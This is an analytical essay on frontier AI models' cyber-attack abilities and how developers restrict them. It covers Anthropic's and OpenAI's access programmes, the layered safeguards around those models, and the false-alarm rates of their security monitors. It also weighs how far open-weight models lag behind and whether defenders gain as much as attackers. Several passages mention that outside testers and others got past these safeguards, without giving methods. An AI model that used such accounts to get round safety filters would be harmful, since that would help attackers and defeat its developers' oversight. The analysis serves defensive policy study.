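Anthropic withheld its model entirely from ordinary customers, while OpenAI sold them Astra but blocked it from doing advanced cyber work. eWeek reports that the standard version of Astra refuses even to write the demonstration exploits that engineers use to confirm a flaw. Anthropic's approach is safer as long as nobody steals the model or a user's login, because criminals without an account have no chance to get around a filter. But it also prevents everyone else without access from using the model for ordinary programming. OpenAI keeps that benefit and the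 revenue, but depends on its filter to stop misuse.

### How the safeguards work together

OpenAI described its layers of protection in most detail for GPT-5.3-Codex. First, it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests to steal passwords. Second, a fast filter picks out any conversation about cybersecurity and passes it to a slower model, which assesses how dangerous the content is and can block it.

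In the third layer, OpenAI adds up each account's suspicious activity over time, and experts review the worst cases before the company restricts or bans a user. In the fourth, users who often do high-risk security work must prove who they are to keep access to the model's advanced abilities.

Layered safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. If refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 20% of those, only 2% get past both. But requests that seem harmless enough to get past refusal training may well get past the filter too. In the worst case, the filter misses all of them, and 10% get through. Outside testers have found ways past such filters, including the one on GPT-5.3-Codex.

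It is hard to measure how often safeguards fail, because developers and researchers often use another AI model to judge the answers. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models. The AI judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a researcher who read those answers found nothing in them that anyone could use to cause harm. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 61% as successful and the researcher counted 46%. Only one person read the answers, and only part of the test concerned hacking, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the judge's error. An automated judge can make a safeguard look much worse than it is, and can do so more for one model than for another.

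### Why defenders and attackers look alike

A bank may hire a tester to break into its network. The tester wants the same help as a thief but has the bank's permission, which the model usually cannot check. A filter for exploits therefore blocks people who write them as part of their job, whereas a filter for instructions on making a nerve agent blocks very few people with a good reason to ask.

OpenAI sorts cybersecurity requests into three groups. Low-risk requests have an obvious legitimate use, such as education. High-risk requests involve work that both attackers and defenders do, such as large-scale scanning or complex exploits. Harmful requests would damage or steal from somebody else's systems. The filter is designed to catch the last two groups, so it can classify a request correctly as high-risk and still block a defender.

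GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor also makes many mistakes. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, it caught 77.8% of the user messages it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of the messages it flagged belonged in the two riskier groups. For the model's answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous exchanges. Ordinary traffic contains easier cases, which should reduce the errors, but a much smaller share of it comes from attackers, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms.

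To use invented numbers, suppose a developer receives 100,000 security requests a day, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A loose filter blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the others. A strict filter blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 20% of the others. The developer can also vet its users and exempt those it trusts from the filter. In the last two rows, vetting exempts 80% of legitimate requests, along with a few from attackers who have fooled the developer or stolen a trusted account.

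| Set-up | Attackers' requests that get through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 100 | 4,950 |
| Strict filter | 10 | 19,800 |
| Strict filter with vetting; 2% of attackers' requests exempt | 30 | 3,960 |
| Strict filter with vetting; 10% of attackers' requests exempt | 109 | 3,960 |

Moving from the loose filter to the strict one stops 90 more harmful requests but blocks 14,850 more legitimate ones, or 165 for each harmful request stopped. Vetting improves this tradeoff because it gives the developer information that isn't in the request. If 2% of attackers' requests are exempt, the developer stops more harmful requests and blocks fewer legitimate ones than with the loose filter. But once attackers can get about 9% of their requests exempted, vetting no longer stops more harmful requests than the loose filter, so a developer that vets carelessly may do worse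 than one that doesn't vet.

Monitoring accounts has a similar problem. A serious attack takes many requests, which gives the developer many chances to notice it. But an honest security engineer who sends 100 requests a day will trigger five false alarms a day under the loose filter, so the developer can't ban everyone with five alarms without having somebody check what they were doing.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

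### Glasswing and Daybreak

Project Glasswing began as a small programme. Its 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also let more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software use Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source code. Besides the usage credits, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

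OpenAI set out to reach more people. In February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, it offered $10 million in credits for defensive work, according to Fortune (2026). In May it introduced Daybreak as a less restrictive alternative to Anthropic's programme. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls Daybreak "more open" but "still carefully gated". OpenAI has since raised its offer of credits to $1 billion, according to its *Daybreak*. Credits cost a developer less than their face value because it pays only for the computing power behind them, so neither company's figure measures what it spent.

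In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* explains that Daybreak Blue gives most company security teams access for work such as checking code, analysing malicious software and testing repairs. Daybreak Red allows selected partners to test exploits and attempt authorised break-ins. Because the riskier work is restricted to Red, someone who fools OpenAI into granting Blue access still does not get everything the models can do.

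Security firms can also use the models on behalf of their clients. OpenAI says that the firm does not pass its access on to clients, and that the safeguards can include identity checks, an agreed scope for each test and human oversight. A hospital without security experts can then benefit from a restricted model without having to protect an account from attackers.

The two companies' programmes have become more alike. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals, who face fewer blocks on their work and can use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members will move into one of the tiers.

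Each organisation added to a restricted-access programme gives attackers another possible way to gain access. If every organisation has a 0.5% chance each year of losing control of its access, and the chances are independent, a programme with 50 members has a 22% chance of at least one such loss in a year. With 1,000 members, the chance is more than 99%. A large programme can't expect to prevent every theft, so it has to be able to detect a stolen account and shut it down quickly.

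### How far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic predicts in *Defense at the pace threats now demand* that these cyber abilities will be widely accessible "within months", and OpenAI also considers it unlikely that they will stay concentrated. Restricted access delays their spread, roughly for as long as open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

In July 2026 AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models on its cyber tests. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months. Lyptus also estimates that models' time horizon doubles every 5.7 months, so by its figures the best open-weight models can manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

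Results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show that the lag differs between skills. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the findings of a joint assessment of the model, which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published on 23 July. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

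Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish that attack, on 7 April. Moonshot planned to publish K3's parameters by 27 July, 111 days later. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gained less than four months before a model with some success at attacking weakly defended networks was due to become openly available. K3's reliability is unclear, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

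Closed models were keeping much more of their lead in exploit writing. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model, but it did not gain full control of the browser component with any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models gained full control with about 20 of them. Mythos Preview had reached that level in April, so open-weight models lagged by more than 111 days on this skill, and nobody could yet say how much more.

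AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards for the comparison. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more out of K3 than out of a stronger model that refuses to help. But K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most criminals would have to rent powerful machines or pay somebody else to host the model.

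If the same lag applies to Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, open-weight models will match it between January and April 2027. That agrees with Haigh's forecast for the NCSC.

OpenAI's rules cover the case where its safeguards lose their value in this way. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The first condition is easy to meet once attackers can download an equally good model, because a filter then mostly inconveniences OpenAI's customers.

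### Whether the delay is long enough

In her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, observes that only a few companies can reach a new level of AI ability at first, but that the cost then falls until many others can reach it too. She calls this delay an adaptation buffer and argues that society should use it to prepare, because trying to keep the technology from everyone else permanently would be unrealistic and would require heavy-handed control.

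Whether the buffer is long enough depends on what defenders have to do in that time. Suppose they need 30 days to find a flaw with a restricted model, and the software's maker needs another 60 to repair it. Suppose also that the share of users who haven't installed the repair then halves every 30 days for ordinary computers and every 90 days for equipment that is hard to update, such as factory machines.

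| Lag of open-weight models | Days left to install the repair | Ordinary computers still exposed | Hard-to-update equipment still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32 | 48% | 78% |
| 5.7 months | 83 | 15% | 53% |
| 7 months | 123 | 6% | 39% |

AISI's estimated range therefore covers very different outcomes. With a seven-month buffer, most ordinary computers are safe before attackers can find the same flaw with an open-weight model, but with a four-month buffer nearly half are still exposed. Even the longest buffer leaves more than a third of hard-to-update equipment exposed.

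Saving a month anywhere in this process helps as much as adding a month to the lag. With a lag of 5.7 months, the share of ordinary computers left exposed would fall from 15% to 7% if the software's maker took 30 days instead of 60. Governments that can't slow down Moonshot may still be able to help software makers work faster. The lag begins when the first closed model acquires the ability, so a developer that spends two months deciding whom to trust uses up two months of it.

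The calculation is optimistic in assuming that attackers learn about a flaw only when they have a model that can find it. In practice, they can also learn where to look from a published repair, as the operator of exploit_agent knew. The buffer gives the most protection before the repair is published, and after that users have to install it quickly, however long the lag is. Defenders will also have to repeat the work with each new generation of models, because a better model will find flaws that the last one missed.

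### What a limit on models leaves out

Riegler and colleagues object that limits on a model address only part of the danger, because the scaffold around it can supply much of the skill. Besides their own experiment with a tiny model, they cite AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better scaffolds. Using an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of them critical. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search ran for seven days on 192 specialised chips, which is beyond the means of a petty criminal but not of a government.

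Riegler and colleagues argue that states and organised criminals already have the expertise to build such a scaffold, and that anyone can use one once it has been published. This answers the possible objection that withholding the best models still protects against most attackers because building a scaffold takes expertise. The spread of ARTEX supports their claim about published scaffolds.

But they accept that restrictions delay misuse, and call them necessary though not sufficient. They also give one of the best arguments for restricting access. A developer's tests show only what its own staff could get a model to do, and an outsider with a better scaffold may get it to do more. If a developer can't know the upper limit of what its model can do, it makes sense to control who uses it. This argument is strongest before the release of an open-weight model, because the developer can't correct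 a mistake afterwards.

They dispute how long restrictions can delay attackers. They argue that restricting one model delays particular exploits against particular products, but that the general level of ability has already spread. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests within weeks. This shows that a second company had caught up, but it doesn't show that attackers had, because OpenAI could apply safeguards to GPT-5.5 just as Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview. K3 is better evidence that the ability has spread, though it still could not write the hardest exploits in July.

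### The US directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government itself restricted access to two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through an export-control directive from the Department of Commerce. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the directive, sometimes described as a ban, only required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. American users were free to continue, but Anthropic could not quickly tell the two groups apart, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the title of a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the department also authorised release to specific trusted partners.

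Accounts of the reason differ. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the trigger was the model's ability to find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Riegler and colleagues cite Anthropic's understanding that the trigger was a way around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the flaws found this way were simple and that other public models could find them too. Both explanations may be partly right, since a way around the safeguards is alarming only if the model behind them is dangerous.

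The government lifted the directive on 30 June, less than three weeks after Anthropic cut off access. Researchers at CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic accepted conditions about detecting security risks, working on common standards and reporting malicious activity.

The dispute was largely about uplift, which had no agreed measure. Anthropic later proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating methods of getting past safeguards, and is developing it with its Glasswing partners. A method scores zero if a public tool could achieve the same result in a reasonable time without extra expert help. Comparison with public tools is the right basis for deciding on access, but someone independent needs to apply the scale because a developer and its partners are writing it.

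The directive was a poor way to delay attackers. A person's nationality is weak evidence of whether they will misuse a model, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A delay helps defenders only if they have the model while attackers do not, and the shutdown took it away from most defenders. The directive also applied only to Anthropic's models. Sixteen days after it ended, another developer, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3.

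## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Some people deny that more capable models are a net danger. The skills needed to find a flaw also help to repair it, and a repaired flaw is useless to every attacker, whichever model they use. If defenders gain at least as much as attackers, defences can keep up even when criminals get around all of the models' safeguards.

### Why more effort can end up favouring the defender

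Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, work out what happens when both sides get better at the same time. In their model, a system contains N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and the defender makes enough effort to find D. Both search at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither A nor D is larger than N, the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

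S = A·(N − D)/N

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable flaws, because the two sides seldom find the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25, the maximum. The number falls to 16 when each finds 80, and to zero when each finds all 100. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

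The defender catches up because the number of flaws is finite. Missile defence probably works differently, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe. Interceptors sometimes miss, so when both sides fire more missiles, more of the attacker's get through, and the defender may never be able to cover every path to the target.

Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to Eric Rescorla an older argument that defenders achieve little by searching for flaws, because attackers rarely rediscover the ones defenders find. In the model, this is right when both sides find 10 flaws, since the defender's work removes only one of the attacker's flaws, but wrong when both find 80.

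But an attacker may need only one flaw. With equal effort, the attacker's expected number of flaws falls below one only when the defender finds at least 99 of the 100. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* similarly objects that attackers can concentrate on the weakest point while defenders have to protect every point.

Defenders can put several independent obstacles in an attacker's way. If three each stop 90% of attempts, one in 1,000 gets through. A fourth equally effective one lowers this to one in 10,000, which offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. The calculation fails if the same trick defeats every obstacle. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists lasting advantages for both sides. Attackers choose whom to strike and when. Defenders benefit because they outnumber attackers, who have to get past all of the defences.

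Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: the attacker's and defender's searches for flaws are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left. Dropping the first assumption helps the defender if both sides use similar models, because they will tend to find the same flaws and a defender who searches first will leave the attacker with little. Allowing for new flaws helps the attacker, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduce new ones.

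Their model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it.

### When repair is the bottleneck

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 hidden flaws. Each month its staff find a fixed share of those still hidden, and they can repair only a limited number. The invented figures below show the position after six months.

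| Share of hidden flaws found each month | Repairs possible each month | Found | Repaired | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 469 | 300 | 700 |
| 40% | 50 | 953 | 300 | 700 |
| 10% | 150 | 469 | 469 | 531 |
| 40% | 150 | 953 | 900 | 100 |

Finding flaws four times as fast doesn't help the company in this example if it can still repair only 50 a month. It ends up with 653 known but unrepaired flaws instead of 169, and an attacker with the same model can find most of the same ones. Better searching helps once the company can also repair more. If programmers add 60 new flaws a month and the company repairs 50, the number of open flaws keeps growing however good the search is.

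### What defenders found with Mythos Preview

Firefox is the defenders' most striking success. Its maker, Mozilla, used Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security-sensitive bugs for version 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in version 150, according to Mozilla's statement in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

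Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". In a passage quoted by the blogger Nick R.J., Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, reasons that attackers could once gain an advantage by spending months looking for a single bug that no automated tool would find. They lose that advantage if models can find every kind of bug that people can.

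Holley also says that the defects are finite and that defenders can find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The defender wins under the same condition in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but the Firefox results don't yet show that Mozilla is close to meeting it. The second search found 12 times as many flaws as the first, so the first had missed a great many. If Mozilla is running out of flaws to find, another search with a comparable or better model should find far fewer.

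The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, comes closer to that position. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl's code and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, emphasized in his post on daniel.haxx.se, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), that the model had found only one. He saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the AI tools the project had already used.

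Stenberg's result is disappointing for anyone who expected a leap in discovery, but it is good news for curl's users, because attackers who search the same code with Mythos Preview or a weaker model will probably find little too. However, curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so most other projects should expect more findings.

Epoch AI looked for a wider effect in the vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The May figure could rise further because public records lag behind discovery.

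Epoch AI warns that the organisations may have found more flaws because they spent more on looking. Project Glasswing came with large usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The flaws are real either way, but if spending caused the increase, the increase is weaker evidence of how much better Mythos Preview is and could fade when the credits run out.

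Participants in Glasswing reported other benefits. Palo Alto Networks said that in under three weeks, frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). The company sells security products, so it has an interest in such claims. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare both found that Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix first.

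AI can also help defenders notice and stop intruders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in *The Defender's Window* that AI makes the first assessment of almost all the company's initial security alerts.

Defenders have to be more careful than attackers when they automate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI tools lack standard quality assurance methods, which makes them hard to adopt where reliability is essential. Attackers don't face this constraint. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong automated response in a hospital or factory can be as disruptive as the attack.

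### How slowly repairs reach users

Firefox's 271 fixes protect only people who install them. Schneier's judgement that this technology favours defenders depends on software makers getting patches to users quickly, which is easier for a browser than for a factory's control system.

Verizon's annual study of data breaches suggests that most organisations were falling behind on repairing software flaws even before Mythos Preview. The study tracks flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists as already exploited by attackers. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully repaired only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days.

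Organisations had more flaws to repair and were working no less hard. The median number of catalogued flaws they had to repair was 11 in the earlier year, and CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that it grew by about half. A typical organisation that repaired 38% of 11 flaws one year and 26% of about 16 the next would have repaired around four each time. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall percentage, but the result resembles the second row of the invented example, where extra discoveries only lengthen the queue.

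A broader count shows a similar pattern. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the number of vulnerability instances, roughly one flaw on one system, rose by 78% to 527 million in 2025, while proactive repairs rose by only about 30% to 63.7 million. Proactive repairs as a share of instances fell from about 17% to 12%. The remaining 88% did not necessarily stay open, because the count may leave out other kinds of repairs.

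Abbasi (2026) explains in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Verizon used more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys. Qualys sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers worry about their backlog.

Meanwhile, attackers have become faster. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates an average of −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch was released.

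This average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and early attacks on zero-days pull it down, so it does not mean that attackers exploit most flaws before the maker can respond. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, confirmed that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

The Mandiant and Verizon figures suggest that an exploited flaw leaves a typical organisation exposed for about 50 days, from one week before the patch to six weeks after it. Installing every patch within a day would remove most of that period. Software makers can remove the remaining week only by finding the flaws before attackers do, and models such as Mythos Preview can help them do this. The two sets of figures come from different samples, so the total is only approximate.

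Kutscher writes that Mandiant attributes the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of intrusions, voice phishing in 11% and email phishing in 6%. Better patching would therefore leave attackers many other ways in, including deceiving staff, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does not cover.

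Publishing a patch also endangers users who haven't installed it, because an attacker can use the changed code to find the flaw, as the exploit_agent system did automatically. If software makers publish three times as many patches, attackers have three times as many clues, and the owners of unpatched machines are worse off than if nobody had found the flaws.

Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC expects a "patch wave" as AI exposes years of neglected technical problems, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. He advises organisations to install updates automatically, starting with internet-facing systems. Because patching alone won't solve every problem, he also wants software makers to use programming methods that prevent memory errors and to contain the damage from those that remain.

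Some systems may never get a patch. According to ITPro, the NCSC's annual review describes old equipment in energy and other critical sectors that was never meant to be connected to the internet. Security staff often find such equipment hard to update. The NCSC had earlier forecast a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines the same problem for organisations that are slow to adopt new defences.

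Getting better at finding vulnerabilities does little for these organisations if attackers can already get in through known ones. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the exploited vulnerabilities were new, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers used cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, to exploit old vulnerabilities quickly and persistently.

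### Disagreements about facts and about timing

The main positions differ less than their headlines suggest, partly because they describe different periods.

| Position | The situation now | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Saxe | AI has so far favoured defenders, by helping them repair many bugs and monitor networks | States will adapt open-weight models into powerful cyber weapons |
| AI as Normal Technology | Most criminals use simple methods and struggle more to make money than to break in | The balance may tip towards attackers; this is uncertain, but urgent action is justified |
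| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Defenders have a lead of a few months over open-weight models | Attackers will find old flaws in many systems, but defenders can come out ahead if they act now |
| NCSC | Attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses faster and at greater scale | Existing methods can protect organisations if they apply them urgently |

Brockman calls the present lead the "defender's window". He expects AI to favour defenders eventually because models will write more secure code and help prove mathematically that software has certain security properties. Such proofs could help defenders more than faster patching does, since they can rule out whole classes of flaw before release. However, a proof covers only the properties that somebody specified, and it doesn't stop an attacker from using a password that an employee gives away.

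Brockman had an OpenAI model check his personal website to show what defenders can already do. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. He admits that many were probably not exploitable on their own. The site was an unusually easy case, because one person owned it and could approve every change, and a mistake would have inconvenienced few people. A hospital, by contrast, has to test a change to a patient monitor's software before making it.

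The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* largely agrees with Brockman about timing. The agencies, from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, expect AI to improve defence over time but say that it will transform cyber threats within months, not years. Mozilla's long-run hope of a decisive victory is also compatible with expecting a bad year or two first.

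Saxe's view and the NCSC's are harder to reconcile. ChinaTalk published Saxe's interview in response to the Hugging Face break-in, while the NCSC's notice covers attacks from September onwards, so timing may explain part of the difference. Their evidence also differs, since Saxe cites bugs that defenders have repaired and the NCSC cites incidents at organisations that often had not repaired theirs. Saxe says that no American government body, or any friendly one he knows of, tracks all the signs of how adversaries use AI. Without such a record, neither Saxe nor the NCSC can show how many attacks better defence has prevented.

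AI as Normal Technology disagrees with Irregular about what limits criminals. Irregular thinks expertise and time have limited the number of targets under serious attack, and that cheap AI removes this limit. If the main barrier is instead turning access into money, cheaper break-ins will increase crime less. The cryptocurrency attacker whose agents reported 230 findings but earned nothing fits this explanation. Spies and saboteurs don't need to earn money, so this barrier protects targets such as foreign ministries much less than it protects shops.

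Sources also disagree about how long the defender's window is. Brockman and AISI put open-weight models months behind the frontier. iTnews reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, told organisations in the spring that they could no longer safely assume a lag of many months. The directorate cited research in which cheap open-weight models reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries. If that research resembles AISLE's, the models may only have recognised flaws in code that researchers had already selected.

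The NCSC's advice of December 2026 is useful whichever side is right. Prompted by the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh wrote NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, he tells organisations to:

- disconnect services from the internet if they don't need it;
- know what systems they have connected and who is responsible for each;
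- find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days;
- monitor continuously and respond quickly to suspicious activity;
- be able to isolate and recover compromised systems while critical services keep running;
- take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them;
- use passkeys instead of passwords, protect administrators' accounts, test backups and practise for incidents.

Haigh acknowledges that none of this is new and says only the urgency has changed. The target of hours is far from current practice, since Verizon's median is 43 days. Disconnecting systems may be the most valuable measure for organisations that cannot patch that fast, because it protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. But a water company cannot simply switch off an old controller that still runs its pumps.

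### Who pays for defence

Defence also has an externality. A firm that neglects its security can expose its customers and suppliers, as the ConnectWise break-in did, but the firm pays for only part of their losses. The maker of a flawed program may bear little of what an attack costs its users. Both therefore have reason to spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

Many essential services and open-source projects cannot afford the AI tools that better-funded organisations can buy. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter with outside supporters, asks governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money. It also asks AI companies for "significant funding", training and practical help, but doesn't specify amounts or how to divide the cost.

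Open-source software is a particular problem because companies everywhere use it, often without paying for it. OpenAI cites an estimate that open-source code underlies 70% to 90% of modern software, and says that small teams with little time maintain many of the critical projects. AI can make their position worse by producing bug reports faster than they can check them. CIS says that backlogs have already forced the closure of some programmes that pay outsiders for such reports, including curl's.

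OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, run with the security company Trail of Bits, is meant to avoid adding to the backlog. Experts check the models' findings, help write and test the fixes, and let maintainers decide what to accept. OpenAI says it has committed $17 million in API credits to defenders. That is less than 2% of the $1 billion it has offered through Daybreak, though the two figures may not cover the same programmes.

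Some of this help is safety investment and some is ordinary business. Giving a water utility free computing power is safety investment, measured by its cost to the developer, because the developer gives something up to reduce harm. Selling a bank a tool that finds bugs is ordinary business, even if the bank becomes safer, because the developer would do it for the money. Training models to write secure code is harder to classify because it both protects the public and improves the product.

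Repairing a flaw prevents attackers from exploiting it whatever model they use, whereas a developer's filter covers only its own models. A developer that wants to reduce total harm may therefore do more good by spending its next million dollars on repairs than on improving a filter that is already strong. But repairs also benefit its rivals' customers, which gives a profit-seeking company less reason to pay for them.

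The form of the help matters as much as the amount. Most of what Anthropic offered with Glasswing was credits, which mainly pay for models to do work, while its much smaller donations to open-source security organisations can pay people. Maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle may need the donations more.
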